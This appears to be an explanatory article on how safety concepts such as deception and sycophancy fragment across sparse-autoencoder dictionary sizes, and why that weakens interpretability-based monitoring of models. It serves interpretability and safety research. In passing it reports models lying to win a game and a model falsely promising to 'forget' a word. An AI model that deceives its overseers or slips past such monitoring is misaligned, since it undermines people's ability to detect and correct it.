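# Feature splitting and absorption: how safety concepts fragment across sparse autoencoder dictionary sizes

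## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and how its units get safety labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units from a long list. The list is called a dictionary, and its units are called latents. Researchers inspect the latents and label many of them, with names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "deception". Labels like "deception" interest AI safety researchers because a latent that reliably tracked deception would let an overseer monitor a model for it even when the model's output looked innocent. How reliable a label is depends on how the SAE learns its dictionary and how people choose the label.

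### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that holds the results of the computation so far. An individual number in this vector rarely has a single meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

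The usual explanation assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. A concept that the model itself represents is called a feature, although Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the word is hard to define satisfactorily.

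A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

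This works because each concept is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example in which three concepts are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength t, the reading along its own direction is t, and the readings along the other two are −t/2. Discarding the negative readings recovers the concept and its strength exactly. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no concepts present.

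### The encoder, the reconstruction and the loss

In a trained language model nobody knows the features in advance, and researchers use an SAE to estimate them. Its encoder determines how strongly each latent fires. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, latent i has a weight vector wᵢ and a single number bᵢ, the bias. On an activation x it fires at strength

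fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each latent also has a decoder direction dᵢ, a vector in the same space as x. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's firing strength, on top of a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to lower the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

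loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which increases as latents become more active, and the researcher sets its weight λ. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and make the penalty almost vanish.

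In a small example, a dictionary of three latents encodes the two-dimensional activation x = (3, 1). Each latent's weight vector equals its decoder direction, every bias is −0.5, c is zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Latent | Direction | wᵢ · x + bᵢ | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 − 0.5 = −3.1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). It misses by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. All three directions have length 1, so the penalty is 0.1 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.3 and the loss is 0.8. Training consists of a very large number of adjustments to reduce the loss. For example, raising the first two biases to zero would give a perfect reconstruction and a penalty of 0.4, which halves the loss on this activation.

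Two of the three latents are active here. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and in practice it is a tiny share of the total. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Those SAEs had between 65,000 and a million latents and an L0 between 20 and 200.

The loss has a term for error and a term for activity, and neither depends on what a latent is about. If latent 1 fires on text about fraud and latent 2 on text about cookery, swapping the two subjects would leave every number in the example unchanged. Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable units that explain the model's behaviour.

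It helps to distinguish the SAE's latents from the model's features, because only evidence can show that a given latent tracks a given feature. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both. Shi and colleagues reserve "latent" for the SAE's units because researchers have yet to establish that these units are the model's features.

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for the size that gave the lowest loss for a given computing budget, and found that it kept growing with the budget over the range they tested. A dictionary's size therefore reflects money and hardware at least as much as anything about the model. Shi and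 colleagues cite a remark from the Gemma Scope release that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features.

### How a latent gets its label

A newly trained latent has an index number but no label. To label it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, ranks the passages by how strongly the latent fires on them, and looks for what the top passages have in common (Templeton and colleagues display the top 20). People can't do this by hand for millions of latents, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which language models both write and test the labels.

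*DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a typical procedure for labeling a latent and scoring the label. A judge model receives passages with the strongly firing tokens marked and writes a short explanation, which serves as the label. It then receives unmarked passages, some of them drawn at random, and predicts from the explanation alone which ones will make the latent fire. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reviews other scoring methods, including "simulation", in which the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires at a particular token, and "fuzzing", in which it says whether a highlighted token makes the latent fire.

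Some labeling methods take less work. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly across about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. This labeled 99.0% of the 131,072 latents, and the remaining 1% never activated. Because the method labels every latent that activates, it doesn't help separate meaningful latents from meaningless ones.

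Labels from fuller methods can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a latent that Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, labeled as responding to web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responded to something much narrower, code in the programming language Dart. Another latent, labeled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), an interpretability study of AI agents' tool use, therefore treats its labels as aids to the reader, not definitive names.

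A high score for automatic labels is also weak evidence that training found the right directions. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. Automatic labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This result does not make labels worthless, because the unfrozen parts still learned something.

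### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a collection of a million passages contains 1,000 in which someone deceives someone else. A latent fires on 200 passages, of which 190 concern securities fraud and 10 are ordinary financial news. A researcher reads the 20 passages that activate the latent most strongly, finds fraud in all of them, and labels the latent "deception".

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the latent fires, here 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. (Much of the literature calls these "specificity" and "sensitivity".) Reading the top examples tests precision, and probably overestimates it, since the strongest firings tend to be the cleanest. It cannot reveal poor recall, because the 810 missed passages, which include white lies and false alibis, never appear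 in the ranking. Automatic scoring only partly fixes this. If one passage in a thousand involves deception, 50 passages drawn at random have about a 5% chance of including even one case.

Real latents show the same asymmetry. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which, unlike most concepts, a computer can check for exactly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Yet the latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. This kind of gap, where a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, can be called feature absorption.

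Recall is much harder to measure for abstract concepts, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged about their own latents. Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried to measure it in a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of several concepts, then checked whether the latent named for each concept fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. For brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, it mostly didn't fire. For example, a passage on the molecules that stop nerve fibres from regrowing through scar tissue scored 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience, but the "brain sciences" latent never fired on it.

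Tian and colleagues tested latents without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that had activated a latent, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored 0.9 or better, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. Human annotators, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the missed ones indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, against 83% for genuine examples, so poorly written passages did not explain the misses. Average recall, the share of new passages that activated the latent, also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million.

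These averages look far better than the results of Turner, Jermyn and Batson, but Tian and colleagues use a less strict test. They test a latent against more examples of what it already fires on, rather than against its label. In the invented case above, their method would generate more examples of securities fraud and could report nearly perfect recall for a latent that misses four-fifths of all deception. They also filtered out latents that fire rarely or depend on long contexts, which removed 79% of the sample at a million latents. The stricter test is the relevant one for someone who wants to rely on the label "deception".

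### Probes, ablation and steering

Linear probes also recur in this literature. A linear probe is a simple classifier. To train one, a researcher labels activations by whether a chosen concept is present and fits a direction that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

In an ablation, the researcher sets a latent to zero while the model runs and records what changes in the output. When Bricken and colleagues did this to their Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Steering instead forces a latent to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Both interventions give evidence of cause and effect, which reading examples cannot, but they do not measure recall.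 A latent may push the output strongly towards a subject when turned up and still be inactive on most ordinary occurrences of that subject.

For safety concepts, a latent that represents a topic may also fail to indicate the corresponding behaviour. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), where models lied to win a game, latents with automatic "deception" labels seldom fired during the lies. The latents a researcher finds can also depend on dictionary size. If two researchers train dictionaries of 65,000 and one million latents on the same layer of the same model, one dictionary may have a latent that looks like deception in general, while the other has several narrower ones and none that covers them all. It is therefore unclear what finding a "deception" latent in one dictionary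 shows about the model.

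## Feature splitting: why one concept becomes several latents in a larger dictionary

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues named it in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same small model. Their clearest case was base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

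The three latents together covered roughly the same tokens as the single one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was harder to explain, but its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, was the clue that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The split between letters and digits, at least, followed a difference that matters to the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a digit token can't be another digit, and the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did.

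Researchers train each dictionary separately and then match latents across dictionaries, so "splitting" does not mean that an individual latent divides. Bricken and colleagues matched latents by when they fired and linked pairs whose similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram readable. The links did not form a tree, because latents sometimes merged as well as split between a smaller dictionary and a larger one.

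Templeton and colleagues instead compared decoder directions and found the same pattern in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents corresponded to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary.

### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small example shows how the training loss leads to splitting. Suppose that a concept comes in three equally common kinds. The direction p represents the concept, the direction cᵢ represents whatever is distinctive about kind i, and the activation for kind i is

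xᵢ = p + 0.5cᵢ

All four directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The concept is absent from most tokens, so the constant vector in the reconstruction stays at zero.

If the dictionary has only one latent for the concept, its best direction is the average of the three activations, p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/6. On an input of kind 1, this reconstructs p exactly, but the coefficient of c₁ is 1/6 instead of 1/2, and the coefficients of c₂ and c₃ are each 1/6 instead of 0. The squared error is (1/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/6.

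With three latents, each can point exactly along one of the activations. The error disappears, and the penalty is the length of the activation, √(1 + 0.25) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

With four latents, the dictionary could have a parent along p and a child along each cᵢ. The error is again zero, but two latents now fire on every input, the parent at strength 1 and a child at strength 0.5, so the penalty is 1.5.

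| Latents for the concept | Squared error | Penalty, before multiplying by λ | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged latent | 0.167 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| Three split latents | 0 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| A parent and three children | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Most people would choose the parent and children, because that dictionary has a latent for the concept itself and matches how the example built the activations. But it costs a third more than the split dictionary. The reason is geometric: the straight line from zero to xᵢ is shorter than the route that goes along p first and then along cᵢ. Without a penalty the two dictionaries would tie. Reconstruction error is therefore what makes extra latents worthwhile, and the sparsity penalty is what removes the parent. (In feature absorption, the parent survives but stops firing on some of its cases, which also avoids paying twice.)

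Dorrell (2026) generalizes this conclusion in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proving that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when one particular other latent is also active. A "labrador" latent would fire only when a complete "dog" latent did, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. The proof assumes an idealized dictionary whose firing strengths aren't limited by a real encoder. Still, when Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, none broke the rule on text like that used in training. Some pairs did break it on French or German text and on code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent fired.

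It is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a general concept if a large dictionary has no latent for it. In the example, the model represents the general concept p on every relevant input, but the best dictionary has no latent for p.

### Splits, new concepts and the frequency rule

A larger dictionary could also use its extra latents for concepts that the smaller one lacked. In the example, a second latent for the same concept lowers the loss by about 0.08 each time the concept occurs, and a third lowers it by about 0.08 more. A first latent for another concept of the same strength lowers the loss by about 1.14 each time that concept occurs. Splitting the old concept therefore lowers the loss more only if every missing concept is less than about a fourteenth as common.

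Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this competition into a general model. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. Training then amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ that minimize

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where N is the dictionary size. If every concept is simply present or absent, one latent reconstructs it fully and further latents are useless. The N latents then go to the N most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary just extends further down the list.

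Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries roughly follow this pattern. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they ran the name through the model, generated labels for the five latents that fired most strongly, and had a person judge whether any label singled out the concept.

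The chance of finding a latent for a concept rose with the concept's frequency. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents, those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary's 34 million latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live. Its 50% threshold was therefore a little under one token in 12 million, compared with one in 2.7 million for the middle dictionary and one in a million for the smallest. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

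A concept can fall below the threshold even when the model can recall it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Their rule is also hard to apply to safety concepts. They deliberately chose concepts with a single, unambiguous name, which a word search can count, but a word search can't count how often a text contains deception or flattery.

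A specific concept's frequency explains when it gets a latent, but not whether that latent splits one from a smaller dictionary. The dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones. The smallest dictionary had no corresponding latents, and even the nearest ones seemed unrelated. The earthquake latents were therefore new, whereas the eleven San Francisco latents refined something the smallest dictionary already covered.

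The two cases have different consequences for someone using the smaller dictionary. In the worked example, the single averaged latent already reconstructs 87% of the activation's squared length, and the split recovers the rest. When a concept has no latent at all, the dictionary may miss nearly everything about it. In practice the boundary is blurred, because similarity between latents is a matter of degree. (SAE stitching, which moves latents from one dictionary into another, gives a more direct test.)

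### Detecting a split inside one dictionary

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splits within a single dictionary, without comparing it to another. The concept they use is the first letter of a word, which they can label automatically for every example. Their main tests use Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

The method, k-sparse probing, trains a linear probe that uses only k latents. The researchers first fit a probe to all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the k latents with the largest weights, train a new probe on those alone, and score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The "deception" latent imagined earlier, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 19%, would have an F1 of 0.32.

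A second latent adds little if the first covers the whole concept, but if the concept is split, the second covers cases the first missed and F1 rises sharply. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, the probe for words starting with L improved sharply when it went from one latent to two, because one latent fired on tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another on those starting with upper-case "L". The probe for N barely changed. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, splits were more common where fewer latents fired per token, which fits the role of the sparsity penalty in the worked example.

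Chanin and colleagues do not regard the split of L as a problem. Both latents are easy to find and describe, and a researcher can detect "starts with L" by checking whether either one fires. For some purposes, separate latents for the two cases are more useful than a single one. A split is harmless when the pieces together cover the concept and a researcher can find all of them.

The second condition becomes harder to meet as a concept splits into more pieces, and k-sparse probing may not reveal the failure. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over a hundred latents, each firing on a different 1% of the concept's cases and on nothing else. Each additional latent would raise F1 by less than 0.02, which is below the 0.03 threshold, so the method would never register a split. Chanin and colleagues chose that threshold after inspecting examples like L, and it suits a concept that has broken into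 a few large pieces.

### Whether splitting stops

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, splitting would eventually stop, and dictionary size would matter less than it seems to. Later work gives reasons to doubt that the training loss would make splitting stop.

One reason a concept splits in a larger dictionary is that splitting can lower the loss even when there is no finer structure to discover. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were exactly two true features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. The points in a cloud all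 lie in slightly different directions, and a large dictionary is more likely to have a latent close to any one of those directions.

Makelov and colleagues also found an apparent case in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. A binary feature concerning the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. Unlike the base64 latents, these latents don't appear to reflect a distinction that the model would need to make, though Shi and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether they have distinct effects.

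Dorrell shows theoretically that, with unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary has one for every distinct direction in the data, measured from the constant vector. If two latents fire on an activation, a single latent pointing in its direction gives the same reconstruction for a smaller penalty (1.12 instead of 1.5 in the example above). Activations that differ only in strength can share a latent. A larger penalty weight λ stops the splitting sooner, because adding a latent no longer lowers the total loss once every remaining reconstruction error is small relative to λ.

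Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, observed a similar effect of the penalty in trained networks. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Their networks learned three "sparse parity" tasks, each of which involves determining whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. Because the tasks are simple, they limit how many meaningful features a network could have. They then trained dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the network's 64-neuron hidden layer.

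With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. At 0.01, the number kept rising over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

Their count was not the number of latents, however. They calculated each latent's share of the total firing strength, pᵢ, and defined the number of effective features as

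F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10, but latents that rarely fire add very little. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active but F was only 5,600. F can therefore plateau while the number of rarely used latents keeps growing, and a fragmented safety concept might take the form of such latents. The threshold of 0.1 also can't simply carry over to a language model, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks analyzed with identical settings.

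### Concepts that form a continuum

Some concepts, such as temperature and colour, vary continuously, and models often represent them as curves or surfaces in activation space, called feature manifolds. A dictionary can cover a curve with a few latents that span the space it lies in, or with many latents that each fire on a short stretch, and nothing about the concept determines where those stretches should end.

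Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to see how many latents they would use for each. For a circle, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents. For higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling slowly at 10,000 or more. In a real dictionary, common manifolds might therefore use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

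Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, the number covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Michaud and colleagues estimate an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents fire, and a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would cover only about 4.5 times as many features.

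Michaud and colleagues' best evidence against this outcome is that the tiling stopped when the points also varied in intensity (their distance from zero). The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. This is probably because the encoder activates a latent when wᵢ · x exceeds a fixed threshold, which can pick out a narrow stretch of a circle only if all the points are equally far from zero. In these experiments the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2, and a latent sensitive enough to fire on points at 0.5 would fire across more than 150 degrees of the circle at 2. Dorrell's idealized dictionary has no such restriction, which may be why it keeps splitting where real SAEs stop. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case, but leave open which case describes real dictionaries.

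Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They first checked that the curves affect the model's output. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities also changed smoothly. They then trained five types of SAE and examined how each reconstructed concepts such as years, days and colours.

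None of the dictionaries Bhalla and colleagues used represented a continuous concept with a compact group of latents. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents that each concept's dimensions would require, and individual latents covered overlapping patches. When the concept was the calendar year, some latents fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. This shows that real dictionaries do cut continuous concepts into more pieces than necessary, but the study used only two dictionary sizes, 8 and 16 times the width of the activations, so it can't show that the number of pieces grows without limit.

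They also tried to regroup latents that belonged to the same concept, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Similar decoder directions did not reliably identify these groups. Firing patterns worked better, including cases where two latents tended not to fire together because they covered different parts of the same curve. A method based on such patterns, applied to a whole dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. The test was small, but it is relevant to how researchers count splits. Templeton and colleagues found the eleven San Francisco latents by searching for similar decoder directions, which can miss latents for the same concept whose directions differ.

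## Lying, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries

Some of the best-known latents with labels about lying, power-seeking and flattery come from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. All three decompose activations from the same layer, so comparing them could in principle show what happens to a safety concept as a dictionary grows. The published material allows only part of that comparison, because it contains dozens of safety latents but doesn't include results for any one safety concept at all three sizes.

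### The dictionaries and the search for safety latents

The layer is halfway through the model, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract concepts. The activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
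| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents may leave up to 35% of it unexplained.

The dictionaries' training text resembled the web pages and books used to train language models and included no conversations between a user and an assistant. The labels are based mostly on passages from forum posts, news and film dialogue. A label such as "deception" therefore describes text in which people deceive each other.

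Templeton and colleagues found their safety latents by searching for particular concepts, usually by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which latents fired most strongly. They got better results from sets of prompts, some written by Claude (for example, stories of AIs pretending to be good), keeping only the latents that fired on every prompt in the set and on none in a contrasting set. They also looked at latents with similar decoder directions, and at latents with a large estimated effect on the model's next word. These searches can find a latent for a concept somebody thought of, but they aren't designed to find every latent for that concept, and the paper doesn't report running each search in all three dictionaries.

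### The published latents

The main text presents eight latents under its headings for sycophancy and for deception, power-seeking and manipulation. An appendix lists 90 safety-relevant latents under its own headings, and the two groupings are inconsistent.

| Label in the main text | Heading in the main text | Dictionary | Heading in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | Sycophancy | 1M | Not listed |
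| Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | Sycophancy | 34M | Deception and social manipulation |
| Sarcastic praise | Sycophancy | 34M | Bias and misinformation |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Deception and power-seeking | 1M | Not listed |
| Influence and manipulation | Deception and power-seeking | 34M | Not listed |
| Treacherous turns | Deception and power-seeking | 34M | Deception and social manipulation |
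| Biding time and hiding strength | Deception and power-seeking | 34M | Deception and social manipulation |
| Self-improving AI | Deception and power-seeking | 34M | Dangers of artificial intelligence |

The three sycophancy latents come from two dictionaries and respond to rather different things, so they may not be pieces of one concept. The sycophantic praise latent fires on courtiers flattering the emperor Nero. The "me too" latent fires when a speaker mentions being an orphan too, or having braces too. The sarcastic praise latent fires on forum insults, such as telling someone that their massive intellect is wasted on the site. These examples don't show whether the 34M dictionary has its own latent for sycophantic praise, or whether the 1M dictionary has one for sarcasm.

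Of the 90 latents in the appendix, 22 come from the 1M dictionary, 68 from the 34M dictionary and none from the 4M dictionary. All five latents under "situational awareness" come from the 1M dictionary, and all eleven under "dangers of artificial intelligence" come from the 34M dictionary. Of the ten under the deception heading, nine come from the 34M dictionary and one from the 1M dictionary. None of the ten is labelled simply "lying". The closest is a 34M latent for people pretending to do things or lying about what they have done.

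The paper therefore does not show the complete family of features for any safety concept at any dictionary size, and it does not count those features across the three sizes as it does for San Francisco.

### Huben's tally

In his June 2024 post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben, who co-wrote one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, used the appendix to roughly check how likely an SAE is to find a latent for a concept that matters. Precision and recall don't measure this, because they describe a latent already found. For each of the 22 latents from the 1M dictionary, Huben looked for a related one among the 68 from the 34M dictionary, and he found a match for seven.

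| 1M latent | Huben's match in the 34M list |
|---|---|
| Villainous plots to take over the world | Desire to seize power |
| People planning terrorist attacks | Bomb-making, explosives and terrorist tactics |
| Making weapons or drugs | How to make (often illegal) drugs |
| Risk of terrorism or other malicious attacks | Terrorists or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
| Criminal behaviour of various kinds | Violence, illegality, discrimination and other offensive concepts |
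| Biological weapons and warfare | Biological weapons and viruses |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | People fooling, tricking or deceiving others |

The 15 without a match included betrayal and double-crossing, phishing attacks, traps, political revolution, and spying on someone without their knowledge. Huben concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of latents. He wrote that even if one latent in Claude would solve AI alignment, finding it might depend on the random seed used in training.

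A commenter replied that the published list was not exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident that, using Anthropic's tool for browsing the latents, they could find 34M counterparts for at least some of the 1M latents Huben had listed. Huben thought this plausible but asked how the researchers had found the latents, because the list seemed to contain neatly matched pairs, which random checking would be unlikely to produce.

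A latent missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. The search methods suggest this, since trying similar prompts on two dictionaries will produce some matched pairs but not a complete list. The paper also supports the commenter, because its appendix omits three of the eight latents in the main text. The appendix also lists no 1M latent on the dangers of AI, though another part of the paper describes one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity.

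The matching also depends on judgment, because Huben worked from short labels, and another reader could reasonably count more or fewer than seven matches. He left phishing unmatched, although the 34M list includes a latent for scam and spam emails. He also left betrayal unmatched, although the passages that most strongly activate the "treacherous turns" latent include prosecutors who go back on their word once a suspect confesses, which is a kind of betrayal. But several of his seven matches are loose. One pairs planning an attack with making a bomb, and only the two labels for biological weapons mean nearly the same thing.

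The tally shows that the published lists give little evidence that safety latents persist from one dictionary size to another. It can't show that 15 concepts disappeared, and it can't measure splitting because Huben gave each 1M latent at most one partner.

Even a confirmed disappearance would be hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", and a larger dictionary might represent betrayal in a similar way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no latent in one dictionary that marked confabulation, the confident invention of facts. But that dictionary explained only half the variance in the activations, so the signal could have been in the unexplained half.

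A better test would be to run the passages that activate the 1M "betrayal" latent through the 34M dictionary and record which latents fire. Outsiders can't do this because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

### The warning about messy feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues say "messy feature splitting" is one way their safety results could be misleading. Some results might change, they write, if different sets of fine-grained concepts about AIs or dishonesty were grouped together in the latents. They say they had seen no evidence of this, but that is only mildly reassuring because they don't report comparing the dishonesty latents across the three dictionaries.

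An experiment in "Scaling Monosemanticity" shows how the grouping could matter. The paper lists twelve latents, all from the 1M dictionary, that fired strongly on questions to the model about itself, such as "How do you feel?", but not on a question about the weather. They include latents for ghosts and spirits, employees doing a service job, people who insincerely reply "I'm fine", and self-aware AI that threatens humanity.

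The last of these latents may be less alarming than it sounds, because the 34M dictionary divides the subject of dangerous AI much more finely. It has separate latents for malicious self-aware AI, for warnings by prominent figures, and for discussion of how AI must not harm humans. If the 1M latent covers all of these, we can't tell from its activation which one is involved. With the 34M dictionary, the same questions might activate the latent about not harming humans, which would leave a very different impression. Templeton and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may use a latent about harmful AI when it explains that its training made it harmless.

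"Scaling Monosemanticity" comes closest to mapping a safety-relevant concept across dictionary sizes when it examines a latent for inner conflict, which was active just before the model falsely agreed to "forget" a word. Among the latents with similar directions, those for balancing trade-offs lay near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and far from those for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle. These latents didn't form clean clusters, and the paper doesn't count how many times the inner conflict latent split. If a larger dictionary divided inner conflict along these lines, the latent active before the false promise might be one for trade-offs or one for guilt, and a researcher would probably draw different conclusions from each.

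### Sycophancy and refusal in open models

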